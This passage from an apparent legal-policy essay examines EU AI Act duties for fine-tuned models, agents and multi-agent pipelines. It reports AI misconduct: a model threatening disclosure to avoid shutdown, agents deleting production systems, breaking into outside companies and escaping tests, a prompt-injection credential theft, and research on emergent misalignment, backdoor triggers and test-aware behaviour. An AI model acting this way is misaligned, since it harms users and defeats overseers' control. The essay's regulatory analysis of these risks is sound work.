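If the developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A chemistry fine-tune that takes 10^22 FLOP uses 1/2,000 of that, so the second firm does not become a provider. The Guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they do.

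If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose AI models.

Under this fallback, a modifier's legal status could depend on what the original developer chooses to disclose. In the example, a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is only a twelfth of the original training compute, so a firm that made it would become a provider only if it didn't know the original figure. According to the European Commission, the developer must record its computing resources in the documentation for authorities, but the list of information for downstream companies does not include them.

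Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on the duties in Article 55 and must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier's documentation under Article 53 need only cover the modification. The Commission does not state a similar limit for the risk assessment, and such a limit would be hard to apply, because the danger of a model fine-tuned on chemistry depends on what the original model could already do.

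According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the consultation draft of spring 2025 had a second test, under which a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its own compute took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP. They welcomed this test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding Article 55 by dividing up the work. Section 3.2 of the final text has no such test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is 22% of the original. Neither company crosses a threshold, although the Commission could still designate the model.

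The European Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026. In May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the Guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the matching day and month suggest an error in the year.

### Why the Commission counts compute

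The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A high threshold also spares businesses of any size that change a model only slightly. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that such businesses "should not be unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

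The threshold is relative for fairness. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so training on the same chemistry papers takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data. With a relative threshold, model size cancels out, and the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on a third as much data as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 5 trillion.

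The rule's weakness is that it measures how much the modifier taught the model, not what the modifier taught it. The Commission expects few modifiers to cross the threshold at present and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". More may cross it as fine-tuning becomes more intensive. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after the initial run may have made up 40% of the compute for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

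### What paragraph 65 implies

In paragraph 65, the European Commission explains why modifiers above the threshold should have the duties of a provider. It reasons that authorities and downstream companies may need to know about such a large change, and that the modifier has probably used enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a public summary. The Commission adds that if the original model had systemic risk, its provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such modifications.

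There are good reasons to think the original provider must foresee the risks of smaller changes. If it couldn't foresee their effects, the Commission's reason for shifting the duty to the modifier would apply below the threshold too. A modifier below the threshold also has no duty under Article 55, so if the original provider doesn't have to consider the risk, nobody does. Orrick finds an "implicit suggestion" in the Guidelines that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though that provider did not modify anything.

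EU product law supports the same answer. The Commission relies on its Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, under which an important change can turn a product into a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sets out the handbook's test more fully. The change must not have been foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and it must alter the hazard or increase the risk. Whether a changed product counts as new therefore depends partly on what the original maker foresaw.

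The Commission's text does not quite say that small changes are foreseeable, and treating large changes as unforeseeable would not imply it. The Commission based its threshold on compute, which is easy to count, but a modest amount of training can have surprising effects. It also defines a model's lifecycle to include later development by the provider or on its behalf, then adds that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies the model. This suggests that the Commission did not mean to make the original provider answer for every fine-tune below the threshold.

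Hacker and Holweg reject the inference altogether. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. In their view, the original provider is not responsible for assessing the fine-tuned model, because it did not do the fine-tuning and often would not know about it. They therefore argue that an organisation that modifies a model must sometimes become a provider, since otherwise nobody would have to assess the modified model.

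Their argument is stronger for the particular bot than for the kind of risk. A developer that has never heard of the organisation can still anticipate that someone will train its model on hateful material. On the middle reading of Article 55, the original provider must assess how its own model responds to foreseeable kinds of fine-tuning, including those that remove guardrails, but not every version that results. This duty would exist without paragraph 65, and it still applies even if someone might do the same kind of fine-tuning with enough compute to exceed the threshold.

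Orrick thinks a modifier below the threshold may still become the provider if it markets the model under its own name, and Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems. Their view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's "only if". Even if they are right, renaming the model would not make its risks any harder for the original developer to foresee.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

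The best evidence that compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should rule over humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave almost none.

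Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and the model seems to have learned something more general from answers that quietly harmed the user. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who did not know the trigger could have missed the problem.

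If each example contained about 500 tokens, the whole fine-tuning dataset came to 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be less than a millionth of the Commission's threshold.

Other researchers soon produced stronger versions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, and in a larger one when the researchers trained only a very small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported misalignment rates of around 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

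The effect can also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and predicted the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model, but a modifier has to look for the problem and notice it before they can fix it.

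These findings do not show that an ordinary chemistry fine-tune would create a systemic risk. The researchers chose harmful training data and mostly measured models' answers to questions, which fall far short of a loss of control. The effect also occurs in small models, so a provider could argue that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The higher rate in GPT-4.1 suggests that greater capability may strengthen the effect, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

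The experiments make it harder for a provider to claim that it could not have foreseen broad effects from narrow training. Betley and colleagues found these effects by accident, and a competent developer could also have missed them before February 2025. A developer releasing a model now should know they are possible. It cannot predict which customer's data will cause them, but it can fine-tune its own model on several narrow datasets and measure the results.

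The loss of safeguards was foreseeable even earlier. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that very little additional training could undo much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models lost some of that tendency even when the data was harmless and the person training them meant no harm. The second firm in the chemistry example could therefore unintentionally weaken the developer's protection against poison-making.

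### Adding a test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a structured check of what could go wrong because of the modification. If the check reveals major risks, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it used. It would have to comply with Article 55 only if the change concerned systemic risk. A significant change in other relevant risks would be enough for Articles 53 and 54 to apply.

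Their test would treat fine-tunes of similar size differently depending on what the training data contains. Well-curated industrial data would usually raise no concern, but hate speech or data known to be seriously biased would. Deliberately altering a model's weights to remove its refusals would normally make the modifier a provider. The test also covers changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to an archive. An ordinary company archive would be harmless, but the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not be.

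They considered a stricter approach that would count every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough testing showed otherwise. They concede that this fits the Act's focus on risk but think it would burden companies that lack the skills to run the tests. Consequence scanning takes less work because a firm can often do it by thinking about its data and intended use.

The scan's main weakness is that it can miss behaviour unrelated to the training data. Someone scanning the insecure-code dataset would probably have predicted insecure code, but not answers in favour of AI ruling over humans. To catch emergent misalignment, the modifier has to test the model's behaviour on unrelated questions after training. A short standard test of this kind might take little effort and would make the scan much more useful.

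Hacker and Holweg recommend joint testing, in which the original developer tests the base model and the modifier tests the adapted one in its intended setting. Keeping a copy of the base model would let the two parties trace a fault. If the base model does not produce the harmful output under standard conditions, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. This inference makes sense when the fault comes from bad data, but less so when it comes from fragile safeguards. A model may pass every test as released and fail after an hour of benign fine-tuning, and the developer could have found that fragility.

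Their proposal also lacks a firm basis in the Act. They reach it by analogy with Article 25, which makes someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, and they accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission already takes risk into account, since a significant change in systemic risk is one of its three grounds for treating a modifier as a provider. Because the compute figure is only indicative, the Commission could make an exception and treat the maker of a small but dangerous fine-tune as a provider without revising the Guidelines. Modifiers would have little warning of this, however, because the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that "most fine-tuning" will not bring provider obligations.

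CERRE concentrates on high-risk systems and does not propose replacing the one-third rule. Its research series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. For high-risk systems, it suggests combining criteria based on changes in behaviour with lists of examples, and perhaps checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. The Commission could use similar checks to answer Orrick's question about successive fine-tunes, though CERRE warns that they would add to the cost of compliance.

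CERRE also says that the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies an AI system to tell the original provider, which would make risks harder to foresee in practice. Orrick finds the same gap for models. It advises providers to use contracts that require customers to report modifications, allow audits and limit what customers may change. Under such a contract, the developer would learn about the chemistry fine-tune, but probably not about one by a customer who intended to misuse the model.

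### Open weights and fine-tuning through an interface

How much a developer can learn about a fine-tune depends greatly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers submit training data through an interface. They can then screen the data, test the modified model before making it available and withdraw it later. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way, so OpenAI had access to both their data and the resulting model.

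In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model fine-tuned through an interface. If the developer counts as the modifier, the one-third rule does not apply, because the Commission treats a developer's own changes as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer would have to keep assessing systemic risk throughout those changes. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, and a customer who chose all the data and sold the result might still count as the modifier. But a developer that hosts the fine-tuned model could hardly claim that it had no means of foreseeing the risk.

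Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately. The developer usually will not know that a fine-tuned version exists, and it cannot recall the copies. It therefore has to foresee most of the risks before release.

Orrick warns that developers who limit modification by contract could lose the Act's exemption for open-source models, although the Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions. The warning matters less for the most capable models, because models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption anyway. Their developers can prohibit dangerous modifications in the licence, but that will not stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

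Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, signatories must implement safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy. A refusal that a little training can remove may therefore be adequate for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where other controls remain, but inadequate for one that anyone can download. The measure's examples of mitigations include filtering the training data and initially withholding the weights from public download.

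This is the clearest sign in the Code that a provider must consider fine-tuning by others. It applies however much compute the attacker uses, so a provider can't use the one-third compute threshold to justify weak safeguards. But it is a commitment that binds only signatories, and it concerns attacks more directly than accidents such as emergent misalignment.

Filtering the training data shows some promise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which would limit the protection in a laboratory assistant that searches the literature. It is also uncertain how well filtering would work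 for frontier models, which can infer more of what the filter removed.

A developer can also fine-tune its own model in the ways it fears others might. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the largest one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported that these versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "high" capability threshold in both fields. They also found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models.

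OpenAI needed to know only what a skilled and determined person might do to the model, not who would download it. The test could not cover fine-tuning methods that nobody had invented yet, which people can apply to a downloaded model years later. A developer that releases weights therefore needs a wider safety margin than one that can withdraw its model.

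## How far must a provider look into products and agents built by others?

A company can make a frontier model more dangerous without further training, for example by letting it spend money, run commands on a server or exchange instructions with other AI systems. The resulting product is often an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. Several agents may work together in an agent pipeline, a chain of model calls, tools and agents that carries out one task. Since nobody has modified the model, the one-third compute rule doesn't apply, and only the model's original provider has duties under Article 55.

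### Recital (b) and the software around a model

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models, not AI systems, as Recital (b) acknowledges. But in the version that Samwald and colleagues drafted, signatories recognise that their assessments should also cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. All of these can change what a model does. A model that fails to solve a problem on its first try may solve it when given a thousand attempts, and a safeguard that works in the developer's own chatbot may fail in another company's product.

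Recital (b) creates no duty, but it guides how to read the commitments that follow. It also applies "reasonably foreseeable" to other companies' software, which Article 55 does not do.

The Code's glossary makes the line between model and system less important because it counts versions of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model. A signatory would therefore struggle to argue that its model left the chapter's scope when a customer connected a tool. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) draws the line closer to the model and would treat even a component that retrieves documents for it as part of the system. Under recital (b), the signatory should consider that component whether it counts as part of the model or the system, as long as it is foreseeable.

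### Sources of risk outside the model

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, which might give rise to it alone or in combination. Many of those in Appendix 1.3.3 depend on what other companies do with the model. They include the model's access to tools and physical systems, the degree of human oversight, its interactions with other AI systems and its number of users. The number of users includes people who use the model through another company's product.

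Appendix 1.3.2 covers a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Two of these concern other AI systems: "colluding" with them, and mis-coordination or conflict. Nugteren distinguishes these behaviors in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Agents mis-coordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate, as when two of them book the same delivery van. They conflict when their goals compete and they harm each other or third parties. They collude when they cooperate at others' expense, for example by keeping prices high.

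Appearing in these lists does not make something a systemic risk. A signatory that found its model tended to fix prices would still have to apply the conditions in Appendix 1.2.1, unless that tendency could contribute to one of the four specified risks, such as loss of control.

### Tests with realistic tools

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test their models with suitable tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, stores its notes and passes its output to tools.

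The tests must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must match the context in which the signatory expects it to be used. To judge that context, the signatory looks at integrations planned or considered for its own model "and/or" those that companies already use for similar models. The second group counts only if the signatory knows of the integrations and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Considering only one group would be hard to reconcile with the appendix's aim of not underestimating the model, though a signatory might argue that "and/or" allows it.

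The reference to similar models greatly extends the duty. If a rival's customers have connected its model to purchasing systems, the signatory will usually have to assume that its own customers may do the same, though it doesn't need to know who they are. This is very close to the middle reading of Article 55, under which a provider must foresee types of use but not particular products.

Because the signatory must know of the integration for the condition to be met, signatories that don't look for integrations seem to gain an advantage. Other parts of the Code limit that advantage. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information from outside the model, for example through market analysis. Under recital (g), they should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks. Hacker and Holweg cite a Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications would include specialised agents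 by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in early 2025. Even if that forecast was too high, no frontier developer could credibly claim that it didn't expect agents.

Test results must also be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, which the Code calls external validity. One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real world. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which this difference mattered. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. An improved version, with a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This was one trial with trivial losses, but a developer that had tested the system only on its own staff would have been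 too optimistic about how it would perform elsewhere.

### A customer-service product

Suppose a telephone company uses a model in its support chat and lets it grant refunds of up to €50. The model's provider can easily anticipate such a product, though it may not know the company's refund policy or which customer records the model can access. The provider can still test the model on simulated customers who lie, plead or ask for somebody else's bill. These tests would probably find weaknesses, since Anthropic's employees talked the first vending agent into steep discounts.

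Few of those weaknesses would be systemic risks. Undeserved refunds cost the telephone company money, and an older model would probably grant them too. It would be more serious if a customer asked the support chat how to make a nerve agent and the model answered, despite an instruction to discuss only telephone bills. The provider can test for this almost entirely on its own by giving the model typical business instructions and then asking the question.

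Even the narrow reading of Article 55, which requires a provider to study only its own model, covers the nerve agent question because the danger lies in the model's answer. The middle reading would also require the provider to test the refund tool, but only if misuse of the tool could be a systemic risk. The provider would learn little more by examining the telephone company itself.

### A coding agent with access to a company's systems

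A coding agent writes and runs software for a company, often with access to the company's servers and stored passwords. The model's provider may know this kind of product very well, because some frontier developers sell coding agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. But the provider cannot know what permissions each customer grants, whether the customer keeps backups, or whether an engineer approves the agent's commands.

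The provider can build a simulated company and count how often the agent does something harmful. In one such experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a fictional company's emails. When the emails revealed a plan to shut Claude down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the plan. Models sometimes behave better when they appear to detect a test, which makes simulations less reliable. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations.

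Real incidents make it hard to call harm from these agents unforeseeable. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. It also describes an agent that opened a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and sent the attacker its user's login details. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed passwords for systems it treated as part of the test. Amazon and Google had more control over their own agents than a provider has over a customer's, so similar failures in customers' products are easy to foresee.

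The narrow reading fits this case poorly because it would have the provider test whether the model can write malicious software, but not whether an agent running on it might delete a database. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, argues that agent safety concerns persistent action in a working environment rather than isolated outputs. The middle reading covers such action, since the provider can test typical permissions without knowing any customer's actual ones. The broad reading would also have the provider review each customer's settings, which the customer could later change.

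It is less clear which of these harms are systemic risks. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems on a large scale comes under cyber offence, and one that resists shutdown comes under loss of control. Signatories must always assess both of these risks. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood an instruction may come under neither, and the signatory would have to decide whether accidental deletion meets the Act's definition. Such accidents could easily spread through thousands of companies that use the same model. They may also be specific to high-impact capabilities, because few companies would have given a weaker model access to their live systems.

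### A purchasing pipeline with agents from three providers

Suppose a software company builds a hospital purchasing pipeline from three agents, each running on a different provider's model. The first forecasts how much of a medicine a hospital needs, the second negotiates with suppliers, and the third approves the order and pays.

During a shortage, the forecasting agent adds 20% to last week's order as a precaution. The negotiating agent adds another 10% to get a volume discount. The approving agent accepts any order up to 35% larger than the previous one. Each increase is reasonable on its own, and together they raise the order by 32% a week, just within the limit. A hospital that started with 100 boxes a week would order about 300 after four weeks and more than 900 after eight. If many hospitals used the pipeline, they would turn a mild shortage into a severe one, though no agent had broken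 a rule or produced an output that looked dangerous.

Each model provider can know that companies use its model for purchasing, and perhaps that they combine it with other agents. Companies increasingly connect agents through shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, and Nugteren argues that this makes it harder for providers to call interaction risks unforeseeable. But a provider usually receives only the requests sent to its own model. The first provider would see the forecasts grow without learning that the other two agents were passing them on.

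A provider can test its model alongside other copies of it, open-weight models and rivals' models that it pays to use, but it cannot test every combination. If 20 models were available for each of the three roles, there would be 8,000 possible pipelines, and any one provider's model would appear in 1,141 of them. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. At that rate, one team would need about 90 years to evaluate all 1,141 pipelines.

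The narrow reading would not cover the hospital spiral, and the broad reading would require tests that nobody could finish. On the middle reading, the provider would test how its model behaves in typical dealings with other agents. It could give the model an order history in which quantities triple in a month and check whether the model flags the next increase. The provider could run this test without knowing anything about the other two agents. The test might not prevent the spiral, because the software company could have instructed the approving agent to apply only the 35% limit. The software company is also best placed to fix the problem by setting a maximum order.

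### Experiments on failures between agents

The best-known figures come from a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Nugteren describes. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Neither model violated its safety specifications.

Nugteren presents this as a failure that emerged solely from interaction, but the experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* is better evidence about misuse than about accidents. The combination worked because someone deliberately gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task to the stronger model and the harmful parts to the weaker one, which refused less. The experiment doesn't show how often agents fail together when everyone involved means well.

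Hacker and Holweg explain that ordinary pipelines routinely break a large task into small ones and send the easier ones to cheaper models. A model can refuse a harmful task only if the part it receives reveals the harmful purpose. A provider that tested its model only on complete requests could therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work, even if no customer intended to bypass them.

Tracing a failure afterwards is also difficult. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which advanced AI correctly identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Current models would probably do better, but the researchers had the complete logs, whereas each provider in the hospital example would have about a third of them.

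These experiments support testing models in combination, in line with the Gradient Institute's warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." But there are too few experiments, and most of the models in them are too old, to show how likely a large accident is.

### Does harm between agents escape the definition?

One view is that Article 3(65) does not cover harm of this kind because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the hospital example, the harm comes from the combination of three decisions, and simple software following the same rules would produce the same spiral. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in stock market value within minutes. Nugteren notes that no individual system malfunctioned, and none was a frontier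 model. A provider could therefore argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. In their view, the Act wrongly assumes that someone can trace a risk to a single technical artifact, assess it at a fixed time and attribute it to predefined actors. With agents, knowledge and control are spread among many companies, which they call the "many-hands problem". Some of these companies, such as makers of the tools agents use, are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

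A counterargument is that the Code's risk sources already cover harm between agents, because they include interaction with other AI systems. Measure 5.1 also gives examples of safeguards for groups of agents, such as model identification and incident monitoring. A tendency to collude or to follow other agents uncritically is a property of the model, and it passes into every product that uses the model. This kind of spread fits the propagation clause well. Capability may matter too, because a hospital is more likely to hand over its purchasing to agents that seem competent.

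The second view is right about what each model contributes, but the Code's lists cannot make every harmful interaction systemic. Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Code leaves open whether model providers are at all responsible for harm that arises only between agents. A provider's responsibility probably depends on whether its model itself makes the harm more likely. If a model hides information from other agents or helps them evade a spending limit, its provider should have looked for that behaviour. But if the harm comes from three sensible models following badly matched instructions, whoever wrote the instructions is mainly at fault.

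### What the Commission has said about agents

The European Commission has consistently said that the Act covers agents, but it has said little about how far model providers must look into them. Bertuzzi reports in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (2025) that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked about this in September 2025 and cited risks from interactions between systems. The Commission replied with "preliminary observations". According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025), Lagodinsky then asked for clarification, warning that the definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

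In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Her description emphasizes the companies that build agents rather than those that supply the models.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the fullest official answer. It explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. For providers of systemic-risk models, it refers to the parts of the Code on autonomy, tool access, human oversight, interactions with other AI systems and realistic testing. This list, given only as an example, omits the Code's entries on collusion and conflict. The Commission calls its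 views "only preliminary" and notes that the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, deal with pipelines more directly. As Nugteren summarises them, agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose count as a single AI system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among modules. This would cover a pipeline that screened job applicants, but probably not the hospital pipeline, because buying medicines is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. It also does not cover agents under separate control that happen to interact, such as a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent.

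After several agents escaped from tests in 2026, the Commission insisted that it needed no new rules. Soares reports that a spokesperson said it had "everything in place". In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked for information about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The last topic suggests that the AI Office expects providers to know something about how their models are used after release. But the incidents happened in the developers' own tests, so they do not show what the AI Office expects a provider to foresee in a customer's pipeline.

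### Proposals for dividing the work

Commentators mostly agree that model providers and agent builders should share the work, but they differ in emphasis. The Future Society, a non-profit, published a report on agents under the Act in June 2025. In a talk about it, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, co-author Robin Staes-Polet argued that model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. His argument fits the coding agent, whose provider can run tests that most customers could not afford.

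Gardhouse and colleagues, who extend that report's analysis, accept that some risks, such as a model's tendency to produce prohibited content, are best handled in the model. But they argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular setting, so agent builders must keep refining the assessment once the agent is in use. For interactions between agents, they suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information it already receives, since no single company has enough of it.

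Hacker and Holweg would move oversight towards the orchestration layer, the part of a pipeline that divides up tasks, assigns them to agents and resolves disagreements between agents. This would put the main responsibility for the hospital spiral on the software company, which could see all three increases. They also propose a "traffic light" system in which an agent's freedom to act depends on how risky the task is. Small routine orders might go through automatically, while an unusually large one would need a person's approval.

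Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company can observe. System providers and deployers would have the main responsibility for testing agents in their own setting. Model providers would examine how their models behave under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions and alongside systems with different goals, without testing every possible partner. Such tests resemble those under the middle reading of Article 55, and the AI Office could recommend them without changing the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati have asked the AI Office for guidance on what a model provider must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents.

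Nugteren also proposes that model providers document what they know about their models' interactions and state where they have done no multi-agent testing. Such a statement would take very little effort. With it, the software company in the hospital example would know that it could not rely on the three providers to have tested their models together.

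## What must a provider do once harm appears downstream?

No provider will foresee every product or agent that goes wrong, so the rules for detecting and responding to harm after release also matter. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Recital 114 expects them to do so continuously, though the article contains no separate duty to monitor a model on the market. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must also "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the Code, which applies only to signatories.

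### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "appropriate" monitoring of a model after release, so that the signatory notices if a risk it accepted has become unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving log analysis, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. The signatory must take the list into account but does not have to use any particular method.

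The firmest requirement is that signatories monitor their models in their own products, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model and sells. Measure 3.5 does not require them to monitor the models in other companies' products, so the developer in the chemistry example could rely on complaints, news and research to learn about the laboratory assistant.

A signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed. An evaluator could connect the model to an ordering tool and discover a danger that no customer has reported. The signatory cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

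A signatory may have to reopen its assessment because of what it learns. Under Measure 7.6, it must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". A material change in how companies integrate the model into AI systems can provide such grounds. For example, if the report assumed that a person approves every chemical order, and laboratories then began to let the model place orders by itself, the signatory would have to repeat the full risk assessment as well as correct the report. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's, can also require an update.

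The deadline for the update depends on who made the change. If the developer deliberately changes its model, it must finish the update before the changed version reaches the market. If customers change how they use the model, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update after it becomes aware of the change.

### Does the Code reward not looking?

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how their model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. The limit is reasonable, since nobody can document what they don't know. But the duty to update the Model Report and the deadlines for reporting incidents also depend on awareness. A developer can therefore avoid extra documentation, and perhaps a reason to reassess its model, by not asking its customers which tools they have connected.

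Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that providers can have an incentive not to look for incidents. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside organisations. A company that had not looked would have had nothing to disclose, and the AI Office might never have asked it about the incidents.

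Other provisions weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. The Act's phrase "keep track of" implies some effort to find out. Measure 9.1 of the Code requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, media reports and incident databases, and to tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. According to recital (j), information about the causes of an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the signatory hears of it, which is a reason to collect it beforehand. Because the Commission can fine providers for negligence, a provider that deliberately avoided finding out would be in a weak position.

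These provisions still give signatories an incentive not to ask detailed questions. A signatory could read the news, publish an email address for complaints and still know almost nothing about how 2,000 customers have connected its model to their software. Recital (e) mentions agreements to share information with downstream companies, but no measure requires them. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by treating monitoring as inadequate if the signatory could have learned of a dangerous integration by adding one question to its sign-up form.

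### What a provider can see

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see far more than any of its customers can. In the earlier example, 2,000 products send the same model 100 million requests a day, and about 100 of those requests trigger a flaw. Those requests all pass through the developer's servers, but its staff still have to find them. If they read 100 randomly chosen requests a day, they would find one about once every 27 years.

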